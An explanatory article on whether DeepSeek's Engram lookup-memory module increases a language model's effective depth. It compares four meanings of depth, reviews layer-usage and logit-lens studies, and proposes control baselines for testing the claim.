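# Effective depth: testing whether an added module does the work of extra layers

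## Layers, predictions and the memory module behind the claim

Effective depth is an informal term in neural network research for how much layered computation a network does, as opposed to how many layers it has. The two can differ when adding a module, without changing the number of layers, makes a network's early layers resemble later layers of the same network without the module. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a case of this in January 2026. Its memory module, Engram, is a table of learned vectors in which a language model looks up entries using the last few words of the text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, concluded that adding Engram is "functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth".

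### From text to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A common word is a single token, while a rare word is split into fragments that are each a token. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The Engram models have a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, with one learned vector for each, and a text enters the network as a sequence of these vectors.

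Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means stacks of layers (also called blocks) of much the same design. After each layer the network holds one vector per token, the hidden state. In the Engram models that vector has 2,560 numbers. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that a running sum, the residual stream, passes from the bottom of the network to the top, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. For one token, with h the hidden state that arrives at a layer:

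a = h + Attention(h, hidden states of earlier tokens)

new h = a + FeedForward(a)

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the layer computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. It then averages those tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to tokens whose keys closely match the query. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector x by a matrix Kᵀ, applies a simple non-linear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix V: FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V.

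Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this formula already describes a sort of memory. Each row of K responds to some pattern in the text, and when that pattern appears, the layer writes the matching row of V. They sampled 160 rows of K from a 16-layer model and asked annotators to identify what was common to the 25 passages that most strongly activated each row. In layers 1 to 9, the passages mostly shared something shallow, such as the same last word. From layer 10 upwards, they more often shared a topic or meaning.

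After the last layer, a matrix called the output head turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. A layer can process a token only after the layer below has finished with it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of computation can run in sequence before the network makes a prediction. This limit is the network's serial depth.

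The Engram models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek's recent models also widen the residual stream into several parallel streams, four in Engram's case. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model, describes how layers use these streams. A layer takes a weighted mix of the streams as its input. The network then mixes the streams with one another and adds the layer's output to each, using weights it computes separately for each token.

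### How early layers assemble phrases

Tokenisation can split words without regard to meaning. A network that receives "Libert" and "arian" has to recombine them before it can do much with the word, a process researchers call detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding neurons that responded to exactly that pair of tokens.

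In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) extended this idea to transformers in general, hypothesizing four stages of inference that begin with detokenization. Deleting the first layer ruined a model's predictions, but deleting a middle layer or swapping it with an adjacent one did much less damage. Early layers also gave a larger share of their attention to the five preceding tokens than later layers did, which is consistent with a stage that combines neighbouring tokens. They called their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

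Kaplan and colleagues looked for the assembled word itself. They took the hidden state at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a fresh prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, the model repeated the whole word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. Multi-word names seem to go through a similar process. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used probes, small classifiers that try to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state. It found the same early loss of information about the preceding tokens at the end of words like "northeastern" and at the end of entities like "Eiffel Tower".

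The newest evidence comes from an intervention experiment in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). The researchers split single-token words into pieces, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model rebuilt "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. The researchers then copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the distance to the representation of "poor". For pairs that shared the first piece and differed in the last, copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the second layer's feed-forward output closed 53% of the distance. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the current one.

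This division of labour held in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers involved varied with how the model encodes position. Models with rotary encoding, which the Engram models also use, needed 1 to 5 layers, and models with a learned vector for each position needed 5 to 10. The method only works for words that have a single-token form to compare against, so it can't cover proper names and technical terms that always span several tokens, which are much of what a phrase memory is meant to store.

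The standard illustration for names is "Diana, Princess of Wales", from *Patchscopes* by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024). They ran the phrase through Vicuna 13B, an open language model, and took the hidden state at "Wales" after each early layer. They inserted each state, at the same layer, into a second prompt that listed a few subjects with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder, then let the model write the missing description. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the state from layer 1 or 2, a country in Europe from layer 3, a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort from layer 4, and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife from layer 5. When given the state from layer 6, it described Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles.

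One phrase is weak evidence, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the procedure on 400 entities, half of them very popular and half obscure. The generated descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over roughly the first five layers, then slowly became less similar, possibly because the placeholder interfered. Obscure entities scored much lower throughout. The layers of the second run can add their own knowledge, so the method shows what a model can recover from a hidden state, which may be more than the state contains.

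### Engram step by step

Cheng and colleagues reprint the Diana example to illustrate waste. In their view, a transformer that uses six layers of attention and feed-forward computation to recognise a fixed phrase is rebuilding a lookup table at run time. Engram supplies that table, and it works as follows at each position in the text.

Tokenizers often give different IDs to "Apple" with and without a space in front, or to its upper-case and lower-case forms. Engram maps such variants to one canonical token, which shrinks the vocabulary by about 23%. The largest merged group contains 163 whitespace tokens, and another contains 54 variants of the letter "a".

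**Looking up the recent tokens.** The module looks up the 2-gram and the 3-gram that end at the current position, which are the last two and the last three canonical tokens. Roughly 99,000 canonical tokens allow about 10¹⁵ different 3-grams, far too many to give each its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses much smaller tables and picks a row with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the token numbers into a row number. Unrelated n-grams will sometimes get the same row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each n-gram length, each with its own table, because two n-grams that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. The module then joins the sixteen retrieved vectors end to end to form the memory vector e.

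The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a server can fetch the vectors from ordinary memory while the first layer is still running. Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters this way and measured a speed loss of at most 2.8%.

**Gating.** The memory vector for a phrase is the same in every text, and it may be wrong for this one, through a collision or because the phrase is ambiguous. Engram scales it by a gate. Two learned matrices turn e into a key k and a value v, and the module compares the key with the current hidden state h:

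α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The module multiplies v by the gate α and passes on the result. When h and k are unrelated, their product is near zero and the gate is about 0.5. The gate approaches 0 only when they point in opposing directions. Each of the four residual streams has its own key matrix, and therefore its own gate, but all four share the table and the value matrix.

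In sample texts the gate opened at the end of "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales". Cheng and colleagues say that they chose to show the gates that best tracked such phrases, and that some streams' gates follow no interpretable pattern.

**Convolution.** A short convolution then blends the gated value at the current position with those 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier. The spacing equals the length of the longest n-gram, so the four windows cover twelve consecutive tokens. In the Diana phrase, if each word and the comma is one token, the 3-gram at "Wales" starts at "Princess", and the convolution adds the window that contains "Diana". Removing the convolution barely raised the loss of a smaller model, and DeepSeek later dropped it.

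**Adding to the residual stream.** The module adds its result to the hidden state just before its layer's attention. Engram-27B, the main model of the study, has 30 layers and carries the module at layers 2 and 15. By layer 2, the hidden state has been through one round of attention, which gives the gate some context. Layer 2 was also the best place for a single module in a sweep over positions in a smaller model.

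DeepSeek has since used the design in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a 40-layer model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram tables, which now also cover 4-grams. The modules are again in the second and fifteenth layers, as *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a study of compressed Engram tables, also notes. This time, DeepSeek says it chose those positions to balance memory use across the machines that train the model.

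### The comparison with MoE-27B

The baseline for Engram-27B is MoE-27B, a mixture-of-experts network with the same 30 layers. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, activate 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. Cheng and colleagues made room for Engram-27B's memory table, which has 5.7 billion parameters, by cutting the routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer from 72 to 55. They chose roughly this split based on smaller experiments, where the loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters and rose when the share was higher or lower.

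| Measure | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 | −0.012 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
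| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| PopQA (factual questions about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |

Cheng and colleagues report an MMLU gain of 3.4 in their abstract but 3.0 in their results table. The 3.4 gain is on MMLU-Redux, a variant of the test. They trained one model of each kind, so we can't tell how much these scores would vary between training runs of the same design. Still, Engram-27B scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison. Engram-40B, a larger version with an 18.5-billion-parameter table, lowered the loss further to 1.610 and raised the BBH score to 57.5, but the MATH score stayed at 30.6.

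The memory module improved reasoning scores more than scores on TriviaQA and PopQA, the two tests of plain factual recall. This is odd, because a table of phrases ought to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gains in reasoning to depth.

They reported that Engram-27B's provisional predictions approach its final prediction in earlier layers than those of the baseline, MoE-27B. They also compared the two networks' hidden states layer by layer, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA), and found that early layers of Engram-27B matched later layers of MoE-27B. Layer 5 of Engram-27B aligned most closely with about layer 12 of MoE-27B, a shift of about seven layers in a network of thirty.

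On their account, the baseline has no lookup operation, so it spends its early layers composing familiar phrases out of tokens. Engram delivers a vector for the phrase at layer 2, so the layers that would have composed it can start on later work, leaving more of the network for reasoning. They give a similar explanation for long texts, where lookup handles local patterns and frees attention for distant ones. After further training on long documents, Engram-27B scored 97.0 on a test that asks for several facts hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2 for the baseline.

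## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

The claim that Engram increases a model's effective depth could refer to any of four quantities. A module can raise one without changing the other three, so testing the claim requires deciding which quantity it refers to.

### Four meanings of depth

The architecture fixes serial depth, the number of computing steps that must run one after another, so training cannot change it. Serial depth is almost the same in Engram-27B and MoE-27B. It is slightly greater in Engram-27B because, in layers 2 and 15, the gate must run after the hidden state is computed and before attention.

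A layer is in use if removing or altering it substantially changes later computation or the output. Counting the layers in use requires an intervention, such as skipping a layer, and a threshold for a substantial change. The count depends on both choices and on the texts used in the test.

Matched depth belongs to a single layer. If s(i, j) is the similarity between layer i of the baseline and layer j of the modified network, on some stated measure, then

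matched depth of layer j = the i for which s(i, j) is highest

layer shift = matched depth − j

By this definition, layer 5 of Engram-27B has a shift of about 7.

Performance-equivalent depth is the number of layers a baseline would need to reach the modified network's loss or task score. To measure it, researchers have to train baselines of several depths and see which one matches that result.

As an invented example, suppose that a 12-layer baseline uses 8 of its layers. Each change in the table raises one of the four quantities and leaves the other three unchanged.

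| Change to the network | Serial depth | Layers in use | Matched depth of layer 3 | Performance-equivalent depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Add two layers at the top that write nothing | 14 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Move half of layer 10's update into layer 11, which was idle | 12 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Supply at layer 2 the phrase vector that the baseline completes at layer 6 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
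| Add a table that corrects the output scores, using the last two tokens | 12 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

When the phrase vector is added early, layers 3 to 6 may still make changes that later layers rely on. Removing one of these layers then still makes the predictions worse, so all eight layers stay in use, even though the predictions are no better than without the vector. The table of output corrections lowers the loss without changing any hidden state.

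A lookup memory could make early layers look advanced without any benefit, or it could lower the loss just by supplying facts. Cheng and colleagues measured matched depth and prediction convergence. But their claim of functional equivalence sounds like a claim about performance-equivalent depth, and their layer analysis has no baseline with more than 30 layers.

A network can have more layers than it effectively uses, as earlier work on image recognition showed. In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured how much training signal travels along paths of each length. In a 110-layer network, most of it came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, which the paper calls the effective paths. Deleting one block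 usually made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer of an older design without bypasses reduced its accuracy to chance.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reported a network whose performance-equivalent depth was greater than its serial depth. The network had 14 layers, with ten parallel functions per block, and misclassified 6.42% of images in a standard test set. A 110-layer network with the same number of parameters misclassified 6.37%.

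### How many layers language models use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied layers in use mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers. They skipped a layer s, passing its input straight on to the next layer, and recorded how much the update from each later layer l changed:

effect of s on l = ‖u − ū‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is the update that layer l normally adds to the residual stream, ū is the update it adds when s is missing, and the bars stand for a vector's length. A value of 0 means that layer l adds exactly the same update without s. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts because a deep computation might need some layers only rarely. Most of the experiments used ten school-level maths problems from a test set called GSM8K.

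Skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The late layers were still about as important for the model's output, so they seem to do necessary work that depends little on one another's results. In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. Late layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token and compute little that later tokens need. Nearly all of Llama's layers therefore count as used when measured by their effect on the current output, but only about half do when measured by their effect on later computation.

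They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. They replaced a single token's hidden state after a given layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly mattered after that. If the model had worked through the problem step by step across its layers, the tokens for later steps should have mattered into later layers. They also calculated an average layer number, weighting each layer by its effect on future tokens. This average did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of steps in a question.

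Qwen 3 32B was an exception. It used all its layers, and its early layers seemed to work independently until information from different tokens came together at around layer 40. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the pattern in Llama is not inherent to the transformer design. Across 132 published models, the deeper ones scored better even after correcting for width, so extra layers help even where models use them inefficiently.

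Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to the Qwen-2.5 models, which have 28 to 64 layers. They also measured what fraction of the way through its layers each model switches from composing information to refining its prediction. One way to find this point is to compare the direction of each layer's update with that of the residual stream. Through much of the first half, updates tend to point against the stream and erase part of it. In later layers they point along it. The switch is where updates change from opposing the stream to pointing along it.

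By this measure, the four instruction-tuned models used a 0.58 to 0.69 share of their depth on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with no steady trend by model size. The share was 0.69 to 0.75 on GSM8K and 0.65 to 0.71 on AIME24, a set of much harder competition problems. Related models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use a larger share. Hu and colleagues concluded that models do not use more of their depth on harder tasks. The comparison between the two maths sets supports this, but all four instruction-tuned models had a higher share on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, by 0.04 to 0.14.

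The other two measures from Hu and colleagues use the logit lens, which applies the output head to an intermediate hidden state to get a provisional prediction. Both place the switch at the layer where these predictions come reasonably close to the final one. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on HellaSwag, the share was 0.95 and 0.97 by these measures and 0.69 by the direction of updates. For one small reasoning model, a logit-lens measure put the switch at layer 20 on HellaSwag and at layer 1 on GSM8K. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

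Two studies use "effective depth" in conflicting ways. Hu and colleagues use logit-lens definitions under which a network has more effective depth when its predictions settle later. Cheng and colleagues observed that Engram's predictions settle earlier and took this as a sign of more effective depth. A shift toward earlier settling could therefore count as a loss in the first study and a gain in the second.

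In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) separated three of the quantities in a single series of training runs. They trained models that differed only in number of layers, then replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer useful if this raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Useful layers | Parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) |
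|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.9 billion | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 |

Twenty extra layers brought six more useful ones and lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by less than 2%. (The figure for the smallest model is uncertain. Muhtar and colleagues elsewhere give it a usefulness score of 0.75, which would be 9 layers of 12.)

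With a curve this flat, a small change in loss corresponds to many layers. Engram-27B's loss is 0.012 lower than its baseline's. In this series, adding about ten layers to the 12-layer model lowers its loss by the same amount. This conversion does not apply to Engram, which has a different design and training data, but it shows how a modest improvement can look impressive when expressed in layers.

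Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for the flatness. They fitted a formula to about 200 data points from an earlier study of model scaling and found that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly as one over the number of layers. Adding a layer to a 30-layer network would then reduce the loss by about a sixth as much as adding one to a 12-layer network. They think most middle layers make similar small corrections whose errors partly cancel, much like the ensemble that Veit and colleagues described. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) traces this scaling to the non-linear part of attention.

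### Whether later layers can use the room

Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the reasoning gains holds only if Engram spares the early layers some work and the network does something useful with the layers this frees. Layer similarity is evidence about only the first condition.

The results on layers in use are a reason for doubt. If later computation already makes little use of what the second half of a model does, the model does not seem to be short of layers, and a few more may only refine the current prediction further. The loss would then improve only slightly, and a gain in multi-step reasoning would need another explanation.

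But any room that Engram creates would be in the early layers, where networks assemble phrases. These layers belong to the half of the network that Csordás and colleagues found to matter for later tokens, so the extra room could benefit later computation. For example, if a vector for "Princess of Wales" is ready at layer 2, attention in layers 3 to 6 can already carry it to other positions, while the baseline would still be assembling it.

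The layer-skipping experiment could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could skip layers 3 to 8, one at a time, in Engram-27B and MoE-27B, and measure the effect on future tokens. If Engram's early layers now do new computation, skipping them should change later layers at least as much as it does in the MoE baseline. If they now contribute little, the effect should be smaller than in the baseline.

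The answer may depend on how a network carries information from layer to layer. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters with ten different designs for the residual stream or its normalisation. For each design, they made the model deeper and narrower while keeping its size fixed. With the standard design, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. With hyper-connections, which let the network mix several parallel residual streams freely, it fell from 2.729 to 2.699. In a skipping test on the 32-layer models, about 7% of the pairs of later layers were strongly linked with hyper-connections, compared with about 1% with the standard design.

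Engram's four streams use mHC, a version of hyper-connections that restricts mixing to keep large models stable. In the benchmark, mHC did best at 24 layers and did not improve consistently with more. Wang and colleagues suggest that its repeated averaging makes the streams too alike for later layers to draw on distinct earlier results. Their models were much smaller than Engram-27B and had no mixture of experts, so this is only a hint that Engram's backbone may make poor use of extra depth. Normalisation matters too. *SiameseNorm* (2026) found that removing single layers hurt a model with modified normalisation more than a standard one, which suggests that the modified model was using its layers more.

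These results also complicate performance-equivalent depth. At a fixed number of parameters, the standard design in *DepthBench* got worse with depth, so no deeper baseline would match an improved 16-layer model, and the module's equivalent in layers would be undefined. With width fixed, as in Muhtar and colleagues' series, the equivalent can be measured, but the extra layers also add parameters and compute. A claim that a module is worth six layers is therefore incomplete unless it states whether width, parameters or compute was held constant.

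### What a lookup can replace

Engram does not use the backbone's hidden states to compute the table address, as *FactorEngram* (2026) notes of such modules in general. Before gating, the table's output therefore depends only on the last three canonical tokens. Context can strengthen or weaken this output through the gate, but it cannot change the content of the memory.

In the phrase "the capital of the country where her mother was born", the table can return at "born" whatever it has learned about "mother was born". It cannot return the country, because the same three words are used about many different people. Attention has to identify who "her" refers to, and later layers have to determine the mother, the country and the capital.

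A table also could not store every combination in advance. Engram's training text has 262 billion tokens, so it can contain at most 0.03% of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible 3-grams. Most of the rest are nonsense that no text will ever contain, but new text also includes sensible combinations that were not in the training text. The hash function still assigns each of these to one of the roughly 2.3 million rows in each table, but training on other sequences has shaped that row's contents.

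A lookup can therefore stand in for local patterns that recur often, such as split words, names, idioms and stock phrases. It cannot replace open-ended composition, in which a network combines parts that it has never seen together or that lie far apart. This limit is slightly less strict in Engram, because the convolution extends the context to twelve tokens and the second module's gate, at layer 15, reads a hidden state that contains much more context, though neither changes how the module looks up a row.

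*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) can loosen this limit by computing its memory addresses from hidden states. It converts each hidden state into many short binary codes and looks up the codes from the last two or three positions. Because attention has already mixed earlier text into those hidden states, the address can reflect words well outside the window. Each code has only 16 possible values, so a sequence of three distinguishes 4,096 cases, and the module has to combine many such lookups. Although a version with one layer fewer beat the baseline's average score, Zheng and colleagues still describe the memory as a substitute for some local patterns and not for depth in general.

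A lookup also has to replace work that the backbone would otherwise do slowly. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes a case where it apparently did not. The developers added an Engram-style memory at the third layer, but training almost shut it off. After the final stage, the average gate was at most 0.0141, and the memory changed the residual stream by less than 0.85% of its size. Removing the memory did almost no harm, so they released the models without it. Their explanation is that short convolutions in the first two layers already combine neighbouring tokens in windows of two to four, so the memory added mostly noise. Training a version without those convolutions would test this explanation. If it is right, the benefit of a lookup memory depends as much on the baseline as on the memory.

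### Networks to compare with

A difference between a network with a memory and one without it can have several causes. Each comparison in the table tests an alternative to the depth explanation.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Baseline with the same parameters and compute | The modified network is simply larger or does more calculation |
| Checkpoints with the same loss | The modified network is simply a better predictor |
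| Second baseline with a different random seed | Any two training runs differ this much |
| Baseline with more layers | The measurement does not detect depth |
| Module with frozen random contents | The gain comes from the module's other parts, whatever the table has learned |

Cheng and colleagues matched parameters and compute well, though an exact match is difficult. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the networks with a memory used about 40 million more parameters per token than the baseline, nearly a tenth of the baseline's active total, because the module's matrices run on every token. Matching also creates a new difference, because Engram-27B has fewer experts than MoE-27B as well as a memory table. Either change might alter how its layers correspond to the baseline's. A third network with the reduced set of experts and no memory would separate the two effects, though it would be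 smaller than the other two networks.

Matching models on loss addresses a subtler problem. A network that predicts better may settle on its predictions sooner, or form more mature hidden states, for reasons unrelated to layers. To account for this in their long-text tests, Cheng and colleagues compared the finished baseline with Engram-27B after 46,000 of its 50,000 training steps, when both had a loss of 1.63. After both received the same further training on long documents, the earlier Engram checkpoint kept the finished Engram model's full lead over the baseline at finding several hidden facts, and it scored 87.2 against 77.0 on tracing variables through a text. Better general prediction therefore does not fully explain those gains.

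Their layer analysis compares Engram-27B and Engram-40B with MoE-27B, without mentioning such matching or naming a checkpoint. If it used the finished models, the small gap in loss between Engram-27B and the baseline may have little influence on which layers match. Running the analysis on the existing 46,000-step checkpoint would have been an easy way to find out. That checkpoint was trained on 8% fewer tokens than the finished baseline, so it is best to report both comparisons.

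A second seed means training the baseline again with different random starting weights. Comparing the two baselines shows how far matching layers shift without any module. If layer 5 of one baseline matches layer 7 of the other, the seed alone can produce a shift of two, and Engram's shift of seven has to be clearly larger than that to count as evidence. The repeat also shows how much loss and test scores vary by chance, which matters for performance-equivalent depth because a small difference in loss can correspond to many layers. The Engram study reports no second seed. Repeating a 27-billion-parameter run takes a lot of compute, but Cheng and colleagues also trained 12-layer models with 3 billion parameters to compare design choices, and a repeat at that size would take far less.

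The deeper baseline is a positive control, a case where the effect is certainly present. To test whether Engram-27B resembles a network with seven extra layers, researchers should train a 37-layer baseline and take the same measurements on it. Csordás and colleagues used linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model and found that layers at the same *relative* position correspond best. By that rule, layer 5 of a 37-layer network would match about layer 4 of a 30-layer one, a shift of minus one. A network that really is deeper could then produce the opposite of Engram's pattern in its early layers. In that case, Engram's upward shift would be a sign of a head start, and researchers would need to test separately whether a head start is as good as extra layers.

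A deeper baseline also removes a limit on how large a shift can be measured near the top of the network. If Engram-27B got seven layers ahead of MoE-27B and stayed there, its top layers would correspond to layers that MoE-27B doesn't have, such as layer 37. The measured shift would then have to shrink to zero at the top, however much extra work the network had done.

The last comparison keeps the module's addresses, gates and matrices but fills the table with random vectors that training cannot change. Such a table stores no knowledge about "Princess of Wales", but it still returns much the same distinctive vector whenever the phrase appears, so later layers can learn to recognise it. If a frozen table produced the same layer shift as a trained one, the shift would come from the early signal that identifies the phrase, or from the extra matrices, not from the stored contents. *NGM* (2026)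 instead removes learned contents by building its phrase vectors from the model's existing token vectors, without training. Those vectors carry meaning, so only the random table separates the effect of recognising a phrase from the effect of stored knowledge about it.

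## Measuring how early a network's predictions settle

Cheng and colleagues base their claim about depth on two measurements. In the first, Engram's provisional predictions approach its final prediction in earlier layers than the baseline's do. A network that finishes its computation in earlier layers would produce this result, but there are several other possible explanations.

### Reading a prediction from an unfinished state

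The provisional predictions come from the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using OpenAI's GPT-2. The name refers to logits, the scores that the output head produces.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the lens omits. Let h be the hidden state after some layer, u the sum of all the updates that later layers will add, W the output head, and Norm the normalisation that the network applies just before the head. Then

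final scores = W · Norm(h + u)

lens scores = W · Norm(h)

The lens therefore gives the prediction that the network would make if every later layer wrote nothing.

A network could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds its output to its input, so keeping the same format is easier than changing it. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

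In GPT-2's 48 layers, the earliest predictions were sometimes nonsense. The next were words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers there was usually a good guess. After "GPT-3, an aut", some layers predicted "oreceptor" before the network settled on "oregressive". The lens can miss information that is present long before it takes the form of a next-token prediction. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the network correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens found it only in the very last layers, even though the hidden states at the first "plasma" had preserved the word unusually well.

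With a phrase memory, the hidden state at "Wales" may already represent Diana, even though the next token is just a comma. The lens is poorly suited to detecting this progress, which is one reason to use trained classifiers as well.

### From predictions to a curve

To draw a curve, researchers measure how far each provisional prediction is from the final one, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the final distribution and q the distribution read from a layer, then

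KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the two distributions agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. Averaging over many positions in a text gives one number per layer. Every network's curve ends at 0, because at the last layer q is p.

Suppose only "Jersey", "York" and "Zealand" can follow "She left New York and moved to New", and the network's last layer gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows three predictions an earlier layer might give.

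| Provisional prediction (Jersey, York, Zealand) | KL(final ‖ layer) | KL(layer ‖ final) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3 each) | 0.297 | 0.324 |
| From word pairs (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.208 | 0.234 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.594 | 0.277 |

The word-pair prediction reflects how often each word follows "New" and ignores the rest of the sentence. It is closer to the final prediction than the uniform prediction is, so the curve falls. But its top-ranked word, "York", is wrong, and the network has not yet used the fact that she has just left New York.

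The two columns differ because KL is not symmetric. KL(final ‖ layer) weights each token by its final probability, so it is large when a layer assigns little probability to tokens that are likely in the final prediction. KL(layer ‖ final) weights each token by the layer's own probability, so it is large when a layer assigns high probability to tokens that are very unlikely in the final prediction. The overconfident prediction has the right top token but gives "York" only 0.01, compared with 0.2 in the final prediction. Its KL(final ‖ layer) is twice that of the uniform guess, but its KL(layer ‖ final) is lower. Two studies could therefore rank the same layers differently if they used different directions. nostalgebraist plotted KL(final ‖ layer), and Zheng and colleagues use the same direction for Lngram.

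The steepness of a KL curve also does not show how much computation a layer does, because KL is not a distance. nostalgebraist first thought that GPT-2 discarded its input in one jump at the first layer and then moved smoothly towards its output. After readers objected, a second plot showed the divergence from the input instead, and the jump was far smaller. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless take the steeper fall of Engram's curves as a sign that the model finishes composing features much faster.

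### Four streams and one output head

The lens formula takes one hidden state per token, but the Engram models have four, one for each parallel stream, and the output head accepts only one vector. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version of this design, in which the network adds the streams after the last layer, normalises the sum and applies the head. The natural way to adapt the lens is to do the same after every layer.

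Summing the streams has another advantage in mHC, the restricted version that Engram uses. Between layers, the network mixes the streams using a matrix in which each row and column adds up to 1, which moves content between streams without changing their sum. If later layers wrote nothing, the sum would reach the top unchanged, and the lens would keep its meaning as long as the network also merges its streams by plain addition at the end. With the freer mixing of the original design, the sum could change even if no layer wrote anything.

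Reading one stream alone would be riskier, because the streams can matter to very different degrees. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four mHC streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this repaired. When they zeroed streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 repaired 84% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 repaired 59%.

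Cheng and colleagues don't say how they merged the streams or which direction of KL they used. MoE-27B also has four streams, so the same merging method would apply to both networks, but it might affect them differently because Engram writes to each stream through a separate gate.

### A correction for each layer

The logit lens works well only if early layers represent predictions in a form that the output head can decode, and in many models they do not. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token that the network had just processed.

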